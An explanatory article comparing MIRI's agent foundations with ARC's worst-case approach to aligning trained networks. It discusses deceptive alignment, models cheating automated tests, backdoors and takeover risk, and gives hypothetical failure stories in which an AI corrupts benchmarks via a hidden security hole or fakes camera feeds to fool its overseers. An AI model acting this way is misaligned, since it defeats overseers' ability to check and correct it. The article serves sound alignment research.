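# Worst-case theory of machine learning as an alternative to agent foundations

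## Two kinds of theory for AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. Most of this research is experimental, but researchers in two theoretical programmes claim to supply concepts that the field lacks. The first, agent foundations, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers seek precise theories of agents, goals, optimization and rational choice. The second, worst-case research on machine learning, began with the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Researchers in this programme look for training methods that work whatever turns out to be true of trained models, and they do so without first defining an agent.

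### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers called weights. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights or more. They take in text as numbers and compute a probability for each word that might come next. The weights start out random, and an algorithm called gradient descent, rather than a person, adjusts them.

The algorithm needs a loss, a single number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on a batch of training examples. When the task is to predict the next word, the loss is high if the network gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

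w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, w is one weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step on each new batch, and after enough steps the network predicts well. In later stages of training there is often no known right answer, so engineers score the model's outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is reinforcement learning. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, the score reflects which answers people prefer.

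After training, engineers have every weight and can rerun any calculation, but they have no explanation of what the calculation does. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a physicist's account of two weeks at ARC, contrasts this with ordinary software. People can break even an enormously complicated conventional program into subroutines, because programmers wrote it in a language that allows this. Gradient descent doesn't label any such structure in the weights. Researchers have identified a few pieces of structure, such as the induction head, a circuit of two attention heads (components that carry information from one place in a text to another) that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely the next time A appears. With a complete library of such circuits, people could read a network almost like a program, but nobody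 has one for a large model. In practice, developers learn what a model does by running it and looking at the results.

### Misalignment and deceptive alignment

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano defined intent alignment as an AI "trying to do what you want it to do". This depends on the AI's aims, not its skill, so an aligned system can still make mistakes.

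Christiano compared a misaligned system to a bad employee, except that there might be ten such systems for every human being. He imagined a society that has handed nearly all its cognitive work to machines, including the running of its armies. If people then noticed that things were going badly, they might have no other workforce to turn to, and the machines could stop them from taking the work back. At the time he guessed that alignment failures would, in expectation, make the future 10 or 20 percent worse. He has since become more alarmed about the near term. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers built the technology as fast and as easily as they could. The text presents the public lectures Christiano gave in November 2026, with an introduction by the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

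A model can become misaligned without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and scores each program with automatic tests. Training might produce a model that aims to write working programs, or one that aims to pass the tests. If the tests catch every fault, both models earn the same score, so the score doesn't favour the one the company wanted. The models differ only when the tests miss a fault, because the second model can then get full marks for a broken program. In his lectures, Christiano argued that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes make the cheating cleverer instead of reducing it.

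Suppose instead that training has produced a model with a lasting aim unrelated to software, and that the model understands its situation well enough to expect training to alter it if the aim shows. It writes good programs throughout training to preserve the aim until it has a chance to act on it. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to serve other aims later. Such a model can look exactly like the one the company hoped for on every test the company runs, so further good results do little to tell the two apart.

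Deceptive alignment is narrower than lying. A model can give a false answer because false answers earned high scores, without any plan that extends beyond the conversation. Deceptive alignment also differs from a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and a particular input triggers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proved results about backdoors partly because they are a formal analogy for deceptive alignment, as *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains. How often ordinary training would produce a deceptively aligned model is an empirical question.

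### What has to be understood first

Every description in the last few paragraphs relies on words such as "aim", "want" and "try". In its statement of purpose, the Alignment Research Center writes that machine learning systems can show goal-directed behaviour, but that it is difficult to understand or control what they are "trying" to do, with "trying" in quotation marks. One can fairly ask what the word means when applied to a very long calculation.

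Researchers in agent foundations want to say exactly what an agent is and what it means for an agent to have a goal. They think little else can go right until someone does, because people who propose a way of aligning an AI otherwise cannot say clearly what the proposal would achieve. MIRI calls this work deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without running into contradictions.

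Christiano's programme aims to find out what information a particular trained model has learned, including information it does not report, and why it produced a given output. If people had a reliable way to extract these answers from the weights, they might catch a model that cheats on its tests, and perhaps also one that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave, even without a complete general theory of agency.

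So the question is whether researchers must first understand what an agent or a goal is, or whether it is enough to understand what a trained model knows and why it acts as it does. Researchers in agent foundations hope to develop a precise theory of goal-directed systems that designers could use to define an aligned system and to reason about whether a design would stay aligned. Those doing worst-case research hope to find a training procedure that needs few resources beyond those of ordinary training and produces models that do not work against their makers, whatever the models' internal workings.

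### Theory and experiment

Both programmes differ from the experimental work that most alignment researchers do. Experimenters change how existing models are trained or supervised and measure what happens. One common technique uses "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how researchers set up small artificial situations in which real models can show misalignment, see how easily it appears, and test remedies where they can measure success. In the same article, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

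A theorist at ARC can reject a training method without running it, by giving a plausible story about how it would eventually fail. ARC has turned the exchange of proposals and such stories into a procedure called the builder-breaker game. Agent foundations often studies idealized reasoners that no one could build as described. MIRI did spend several years on engineering-heavy research, and ARC has tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on small language models. But both programmes use experiments mostly to check or refine ideas about systems that do not exist yet.

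Not everyone in the field thinks such theory is still necessary. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that he left his safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work; he expects current strategies to suffice. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. In lectures from late 2026, Christiano argued instead that none of the available remedies can yet be relied on.

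### MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, which helped start the field of AI alignment, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its original aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky gave up that assumption after looking into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he then called the Friendly AI problem. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, it worked mainly on building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning from about 2006 to 2012. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

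Agent foundations remained MIRI's main focus for only about four years. In 2017 MIRI turned mainly to a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that this push had "largely failed". He was referring to the work begun in 2017, though readers sometimes take the phrase as a verdict on agent foundations. The agent foundations team continued at the same size through 2021 and 2022, though MIRI did not try to expand it.

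During 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and Malo Bourgon became chief executive. At the end of June 2024 the agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI praised the team's work and explained that the two were parting because Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this type of research would yield significant results soon enough. By the end of that year MIRI (2024) was saying that alignment research in general, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

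MIRI's research is now largely on governance. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) reports six new papers from its Technical Governance Team, all for a workshop on AI governance research at a large machine learning conference. In late 2026, agent foundations therefore still has a body of results, open problems and active researchers, but no longer has the institution that set it up.

### Christiano and ARC

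Christiano earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked from 2017 to 2021 at OpenAI, where he ran the language model alignment team. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, he also led the research there on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, an early paper on learning from human feedback. In April 2021 he left company research for a new nonprofit. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) describes it as an organisation focused on intent alignment.

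The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, when it published *ARC is hiring!*, a notice for a hiring round in early 2022. ARC's stated aim was to develop alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models worked internally. The notice referred applicants to ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where humans cannot check the answer.

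According to the team's own announcement, excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*, ARC also hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and set up ARC Evals, a team that explored how outsiders might evaluate the most advanced models, while Christiano continued to work on the theory. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's measurements of AI systems are now much better known than anything ARC has published. The shared origin causes some confusion, but the theoretical work is ARC's.

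In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton served as ARC's executive director before Christiano returned. Hilton's profile at MATS, a research training programme, lists a doctorate in set theory and work at OpenAI on human feedback, scaling and interpretability. The ELK report compared many possible training strategies, but ARC now works chiefly on explaining a network's behaviour from its weights. Christiano's website describes ARC as developing "methods for white-box analysis of neural networks", meaning analysis of their internals.

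Christiano is again executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which listed five full-time researchers in September 2026: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. He still advises the government centre, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. The foundation notes that in his government post he recuses himself from all matters concerning OpenAI. His main job is still leading ARC. Wiblin, introducing the November lectures, called ARC's work a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that in October 2026 Christiano put ARC's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

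## The case for understanding agency first

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in agent foundations because they thought the work was going too slowly. Whether alignment needs this kind of theory is a separate question, and four texts make the main arguments that it does. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) explained why MIRI cared so much about deconfusion, and Yudkowsky illustrated the idea the same year with an analogy about rockets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveyed the open problems. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth tried to give newcomers the plain explanation he thought they lacked, though he judged that he had mostly failed.

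Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The most dangerous AI systems will be powerful optimizers, meaning that they will be very good at finding ways to bring about some result.
2. Nobody can check that such a system is safe if the description of safety relies on undefined words such as "goal", "deception" or "deference".
3. Methods that developers have tuned on weak systems can fail under strong optimization, so a good record so far doesn't make up for missing definitions.
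4. Researchers therefore need to work out the concepts before anyone builds such systems.

None of these authors lists the steps this way, and they don't all give the steps equal weight. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, present their problems mainly as an intellectual puzzle and leave most of the argument about urgency to others.

### Optimizers that nobody designed

Optimizing means searching through many possibilities for one that scores highly on some measure. Gradient descent does this with a network's weights. Demski and Garrabrant point out that when a problem is hard enough, the best solution a search can find may itself perform a search. Researchers call such a solution a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one people used to select it.

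The standard example is evolution, which selected genes for leaving copies of themselves and eventually produced human brains that pursue things that only correlated with reproduction. People now eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares added that evolution produced these brains with no concept of optimization, so people might also reach human-level AI by trial and error without understanding what they had made. He thought that the more powerful a system was, the more precisely its makers would have to aim it, but he admitted that he could not explain "optimization" or "aiming" without risking nonsense.

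He gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Nobody expects it to take over the world, however much computing power it gets, and one reason seems to be that it reasons about a chessboard rather than the world. But it is hard to say what the difference is. Ancient hunter-gatherers had no accurate physics, and some believed that spirits filled the forest, yet they clearly reasoned about the world in a way that Deep Blue does not. A developer cannot test for this difference if nobody can state it.

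### Checking a property that nobody can define

Suppose the software company from the previous section wants to make sure its model has no lasting goal of its own. Its engineers don't know what pattern in the weights would count as a goal. Wentworth hopes for what he calls a "True Name", a mathematical definition that still captures the intended idea when something optimizes hard against it. With such definitions of "optimizer" and "goal", engineers could inspect a trained model for an inner optimizer with the wrong goal.

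Otherwise they have to rely on watching what the model does. Demski and Garrabrant use a toy problem to show how little this can prove. In it, a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Let BB(L) be the largest number of steps that any program of length L takes to print a 0, excluding programs that never print one. An observer would have to watch an unknown program of length L for BB(L) steps to be completely sure that it will never print a 0, and BB(L) grows faster than any computable function.

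Considering the average program instead of the worst one doesn't help much either. There are exponentially many programs of length L. Even if every program except the worst one were an easy case, the average wait would still be about BB(L) divided by an exponential, which also outgrows every computable function. This is an extreme case, since a neural network is not an arbitrary program and no company needs a guarantee that lasts forever. Testing can still be useful, but this is why someone who wants assurance about a rare and disastrous output would want to understand the code.

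MIRI hoped that deconfusion would make this sort of understanding possible. Soares illustrates deconfusion with the history of infinity. As a child, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no coherent answer. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, developed concepts that removed the contradictions and that ordinary students can now learn. Soares gives Michael Faraday's work on electricity as another example. Faraday had good intuitions but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations that others could build on.

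### Why good results may not carry over

The argument that methods fail under strong optimization rests on Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure. Wentworth tells a story about a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number it produced. When they rewarded total weight instead, it made nails like lumps of steel. An AI trained on human approval could likewise learn to make things look good to people. Even with perfect human labels, it could learn a goal that fits them only during training.

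Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways in which this happens:

- In the regressional form, the measure is simply imperfect. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will on average get worse players than their height suggested.
- In the causal form, raising the measure does nothing for the goal. Umbrellas go with rain, but carrying one doesn't make it rain.
- In the extremal form, optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds.
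- In the adversarial form, some other agent manipulates the measure for its own ends.

They think these problems tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger. If so, a developer could deal with the mild forms, see good results, and learn very little about the severe ones. Soares later called a related worry the "sharp left turn": that capabilities will at some point generalize far beyond training while alignment does not.

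Wentworth argues that the right definition can avoid Goodhart's law altogether. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and makes sure that the radio noise has zero correlation with them. This isn't enough. If a signal X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the leak is Y = X², the correlation between them is zero, but anyone who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The engineer should have used mutual information:

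I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p gives their probabilities. The sum is zero only when X and Y are independent, and then no one can learn anything about the signal from the leak.

In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objected that nobody can ever confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems come from poor generalization, and that approximation is harmless by comparison. Suppose a proxy v is always within ε of the true value u. Let x* be the option that is really best and x′ the one that scores highest on the proxy. Then

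u(x′) ≥ v(x′) − ε ≥ v(x*) − ε ≥ u(x*) − 2ε

so optimizing the proxy costs at most 2ε, however hard one does it. But this holds only if the proxy is close everywhere. Training shows at best that it is close on the kinds of cases in the training data, and a strong optimizer may well find its best options somewhere else.

The radio example shows that some concepts have definitions that hold up under pressure, but not that "goal" or "human values" are among them. Wentworth is unsure that human values have a True Name. He also grants that people sometimes get things right without the theory. Markets and reputations solved the problem of bad nails long before anyone had a mathematical account of either, and one-time pads, a method of encryption, looked secure before anyone could prove it. He replies that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that a misaligned AI might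 look fine until it was too late to fix. This is a reason to want the concepts first, but it doesn't show that alignment is impossible without them.

### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky's analogy is set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. An engineer wants to reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering along the way. A mathematician tells him that nobody knows what path leads to the Moon, and that it probably isn't a straight one. She is trying to work out how fast an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless planet would have to fire a cannonball to make it circle the planet forever.

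The engineer finds this absurd, since nobody plans to fire a spacecraft out of a cannon. The mathematician agrees that nobody should, but she is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find it easy. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's work on "tiling" agents, which build successors that keep the same goals. Her attempts to add up ever smaller vectors, which amount to inventing calculus, stand for MIRI's work on reasoning about mathematical facts not yet proved.

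*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) gives an earlier version of the analogy. It separates three tasks in a Moon mission: getting the rocket safely off the ground, choosing where to land, and working out how to reach that spot. MIRI saw its own research as the counterpart of the third task. On this view, people could agree completely about what an AI should do and still not know how to make it do that.

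The analogy explains well why theorists might study something that no one will build. It also answers the common complaint that these theorists want mathematical certainty about the real world. Yudkowsky's mathematician expects that a proof about a rocket in a vacuum would only make success possible, and that plenty of steering would remain. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky likewise wrote that he wasn't asking for "provable" alignment or perfect agreement with human values. He would settle for a powerful system that did an important task and was unlikely to kill everyone.

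But the analogy can't establish that AI research is in the same position as rocketry before Newton. The engineer is wrong because Yudkowsky put him in a world where the missing mathematics exists, and readers already know what it is. Sceptics doubt that there is comparable mathematics of agency. The story also leaves out one of the main reasons for working on theory early. Rocket engineers can learn from a missed Moon shot, while MIRI fears that nobody would get to learn from a failure with a sufficiently capable AI. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newton's laws were not enough to reach the Moon, since many other problems stood in the way and a good number were at least as hard as the theory.

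### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant explain what they think is missing by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, can alter herself, and has no exact boundary separating her from the rest of it.

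AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is already a good theory of agents like Alexei. It considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, and it isn't part of any world it considers. Demski and Garrabrant want an equally clear account of Emmy, and divide what they don't understand into four areas.

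In decision theory, the outcome is usually treated as a function of the agent's action, and the agent should pick the action with the best outcome. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is one more fact about the world she is in. There may also be copies of her, or others who can predict her, and it isn't clear how far she should treat her choice as determining what they do.

The problem of embedded world-models is that Emmy can't store a complete model of a world that includes her, since her model of herself alone would have to be as big as she is. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a set of full descriptions of the world and rules them out as evidence comes in, which doesn't work well if the true description isn't in the set. Emmy may also find that her best new theory of the world doesn't include the things she values. MIRI's old puzzle of an AI told to make diamonds was meant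 to illustrate this difficulty.

Robust delegation is the problem of handing work to a more capable agent, such as a successor or one's own future self. The weaker agent has to trust reasoning it can't follow in detail, and the stronger agent has to serve goals that the weaker one may be unable to state and that may be inconsistent. AI alignment is the version of this problem in which humans are the weaker agent.

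Subsystem alignment concerns the parts of a single agent. An agent that builds houses might assign the stairs to a subsystem, and it needs that subsystem to pursue stair-building only as part of building a house. This is harder to ensure when the subsystem, like a mesa-optimizer, arose during a search without anyone designing it.

The simplest example of these difficulties is the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it is designed to get as much money as it can. It has access to its own source code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. Before choosing, it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

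The program takes the 5 if it has enough time to search, even though this looks foolproof. Let S be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program finds it, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the 5.
2. In that case S is true. The program does get 5 for taking the 5. It never takes the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
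3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the program's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S itself. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", this is □(□S → S) → □S.
5. So there is a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the 5.

Every step is valid. The program rejects the 10 because it has proved that the 10 is worth nothing, and it could prove this only because it was going to reject the 10. Giving the program a little uncertainty about its own behaviour doesn't reliably help. It might conclude that it would take the other option only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and then judge that option by what a damaged machine would go on to do. Making the program occasionally try each option at random often works, but a random trial can mislead when others respond to what the agent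 usually does. For example, a security guard might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but nobody would hire a guard known to steal.

The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because any decision involves some idea of what would happen if one acted differently, and the obvious way of making that idea precise fails here even though the program knows everything about its world. People choose the ten dollars easily, so the theory must be missing something about how people decide. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect a future AI to pass up the ten dollars.

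### Ideal agents and trained networks

The strongest objection is that trained networks may be nothing like these agents. A language model doesn't search for proofs about its own source code. It might have no single goal, and no separate part that models the world or makes decisions. If it is closer to a large collection of habits that work well together, its makers might learn nothing from a theorem about ideal agents, even a correct one. Some critics compare agent foundations to string theory, because the field deals with extreme levels of intelligence and has produced few predictions that anyone can check on current systems.

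One reply is that idealizations are normal in science. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could ever run a computer scientist's abstract model. The computer scientist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people do run. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an idealization can be too far from its subject, and they make this complaint about AIXI, which avoids Emmy's problems by being bigger than its world. They therefore take the limits of real machines into account, but a theory of agents that fit inside their worlds applies to a neural network only if the network is an agent in the relevant sense.

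Defenders of agent foundations expect stronger networks to be agents. Demski and Garrabrant argue that powerful mesa-optimizers will have an incentive to be agentic, whatever their objectives, because acting as an agent is useful for so many ends. On this view, the theory describes what training tends to produce as systems improve, even if it fits today's models badly. No theorem about ideal agents can confirm this prediction about training.

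Soares has a different reason to think theory would matter. Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand what their programs do, even though an engineer can build a program that recognizes cats without thinking much about probability theory. A theory of agency might play the same role in AI. It might also resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result instead of a single number. Calculating bounds isn't faster, but the user can see how large the error could be.

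In 2018 Soares also thought that systems built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, so MIRI was looking for entirely new foundations for optimization, designed to be transparent from the start. If that had worked, it would have mattered much less whether the theory fitted neural networks. But in 2020 Soares reported that research including this work had largely failed, and developers have kept building neural networks. The case for agent foundations now depends much more on whether its concepts apply to them.

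Wentworth writes that the real test of a True Name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect. For "goal", this might mean finding a structure in a trained network that meets the definition and using it to predict what the network does in unfamiliar situations. None of the four texts offers a definition of a goal that has passed such a test. MIRI's researchers made some progress on other concepts, for example with logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

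### The case in 2025 and 2026

More recent defenders have tended to argue about what kind of subject agent foundations is. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compares it to the theory of computation. The same computation can run on very different physical machines, so once mathematicians had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without rechecking it against the world. If agency is like this, a theory of it would apply to a neural network for the same reason the theory of computation applies to a laptop, whatever the hardware.

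Altair concedes, though, that Archimedes probably couldn't have worked out the theory of computation, even though it is possible in principle to do so by thought alone and he had humans around him as examples of general-purpose computers. Altair thinks people need a certain amount of experience before they can find the right definition. This makes it harder to argue that the concepts must come before the systems, since researchers may only be able to get the concepts right after they have spent some time with artificial agents.

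By mid-2026 some people in the debate were rejecting the popular compromise that agent foundations just needs more contact with experiments. They argued that if future textbooks will include a self-contained body of concepts and proofs about agency, the field doesn't need experiments, and that otherwise experiments can't save it. But discovering a theory can take a lot of experience even if the finished theory is self-contained, as Altair's remark about Archimedes suggests.

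Other defenders argue that only an abstract theory can let researchers see as far ahead as superintelligence. A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* points out that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and doubts that anyone could do so usefully afterwards. This is a fair point about the limits of experiments, but researchers can't check the theory against a superintelligence either. They can only check it on the systems they have, which is why critics keep asking what it predicts about those.

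## The case for searching for training methods that survive every counterexample

Paul Christiano asks how companies could safely train the kind of system they already build. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) describes how he works on this question with pen and paper. He calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most proposals for avoiding this depend on facts that nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how they change as they get bigger. Christiano wants a training method that works whatever those facts turn out to be.

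Christiano drops a method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. The story can be unlikely, but it can't contradict anything he knows about the world. ARC later called this the builder-breaker game, in which a builder proposes a training method, a breaker describes a case where it fails, and they repeat. In 2021 Christiano mostly played both parts himself.

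### Why a higher bar might be easier

The breaker can also win by showing that a method isn't competitive, meaning that it costs much more than training an equivalent model without safety measures. Without this requirement, a builder could propose a safe but useless AI, and companies would have a strong reason to build the unsafe one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, which concerns the cost of producing the system, from performance competitiveness, which concerns how much the finished system can do. Theory can't fully settle whether a method is competitive. Christiano notes that it matters a great deal whether a safe method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unsafe one, and people would have to measure that.

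Christiano grants that a method that works in every plausible case may be impossible, but he thinks the search for one could be easier than the usual kind of research. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often quicker than working out how it behaves in practice. Theorists can also focus on simple or extreme cases, since the method has to work there too. And they don't need to predict what future AI will look like if they have considered a wide range of possibilities.

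One commenter accepted only the last of these reasons. The goal has the form

∃M ∀s: M is safe and competitive in situation s

and the commenter thought that proving something about every s would require understanding how trained models behave after all. Another compared the procedure to a technique from automatic programming, which breaks up such a statement like this:

1. Propose a method M.
2. Look for a situation s in which M fails. If there is none, stop.
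3. Otherwise add s to a list, find a new M that handles everything on the list, and go back to step 2.

This is easier because nobody has to deal with "there exists" and "for all" at once. A computer running the procedure can sometimes prove at step 2 that no counterexample exists, but people who can't think of one may have missed it. Christiano replied that the search was still far from the point where people couldn't think of a counterexample, and that he suspected a method that got there would at least have the right basic structure.

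The breaker also needs some way to tell when a story is good enough. When the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked about this, Christiano said he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. He might start with "the algorithm fails and then it kills you" and fill in what sort of model training produced, why it did well on the training data, and why it turned dangerous later. Then he looks for a contradiction, such as a harmless model that would have scored better or that gradient descent would have found more easily. He can't fill in a billion weights this way, so at some point he has to decide that the story is plausible enough. Shah liked the approach but doubted that he could reproduce Christiano's judgment. This is a weakness, because two careful people could disagree about whether a story rules out a method and have no agreed way to settle it.

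### First example: human feedback

Christiano's first example is a simple system that learns from human ratings. An AI sees through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose video would get the highest rating.

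If the first model comes to understand the world better than the people do, some plans may involve gaining influence in ways people can't see or follow, and using it to tamper with the cameras. A faked scene can look better than anything the AI could really bring about, so the search selects a plan that fakes one.

Christiano adds detail to see whether this makes sense. Suppose the AI's job is to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance, so the design looks excellent. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and might take a long time. He saw no contradiction in it, and that was enough for him to look for something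 better than human feedback.

A commenter illustrated the gap in understanding with a story about dim goblins who train an AI about as clever as a person to assemble furniture. They reward it for the amount of furniture they see, but they easily lose track of things out of sight. The AI learns to switch off its cameras and drag in finished pieces from the office next door. The goblins conclude that it makes furniture by magic. They hope it can help the office next door with its disappearing furniture, because they don't realize the AI is taking it.

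This problem still has no general solution. A more recent essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, gives the difficulty of overseeing systems smarter than oneself as the first reason alignment might be hard.

### Second example: iterated amplification

An obvious fix is to give the people AI help. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing those to AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. In debate, a related method, two AIs argue before a human judge. With either method, an AI might point out the security hole in those configuration files.

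Christiano had put a lot of work into this approach, and in *Prize for probable problems* he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that it was doomed. In his own failure story, a model learns how the world works from a huge amount of video and can predict events that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running. This knowledge is valuable and has no close substitute. But gradient descent found it by searching through many possible models. The AI can't repeat that search each time it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too large to store in its weights. So nobody can divide the search into pieces and give them to assistants to check.

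To illustrate the problem, Shah described a hypothetical model that learns a language from a large pile of text and then seeks power only when working in that language. Its overseers might have no way to notice, even with their assistants' help.

The builder loses whether or not the developers use knowledge they can't check. Their system isn't competitive if they refuse to use it, but if they do, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view end up hacking the cameras, as in the first story.

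Recognizing that a hard case is fatal can take much longer than finding it, as it did for Christiano. He recalled discussing a translation example in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental extra ingredients. He attributed the delay partly to moving into applied work and partly to not having been clear about what safety required in the worst case.

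### Third example: imitative generalization

In imitative generalization, developers don't let gradient descent pick just any model that predicts the video. They search for a description of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with assistants. A good description z should seem plausible to the person and help the person predict the data. One way to write this is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | z)

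Here P(z) is the probability the person gives the description z before seeing the data, and P(xᵢ | z) is the probability they give the i-th piece of data when using z. The hope is that someone who understands z can also use it to work out whether the cameras show what is really happening.

In Christiano's failure story, the best description talks only about atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. It predicts the video by reading the bits off the simulated computer that stores it. Nothing in z says which atoms make up a person or a camera. Let h be a further statement that does say this. Since h doesn't improve the predictions,

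score(z and h) = score(z) + log P(h | z)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so adding h lowers the score unless the person is already certain of it. If the person thinks h is 50 percent likely, the score drops by log 2. The search therefore leaves out the facts people need to tell whether a plan is good.

Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, so it would have to track all its own atoms while doing everything else. Emmy, the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison, can't hold a complete model of her world for much the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of how she should reason without one, whereas Christiano used this limit to reject a counterexample.

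Christiano soon found a version that survived. An AI that can't simulate everything has to describe some of the world in rougher terms, but these might be lower-level than human terms or, more realistically, simpler but alien. A statement h that translates them into human terms still lowers the score without improving the predictions. He concluded that this could probably happen, and went back to trying to improve or replace the method.

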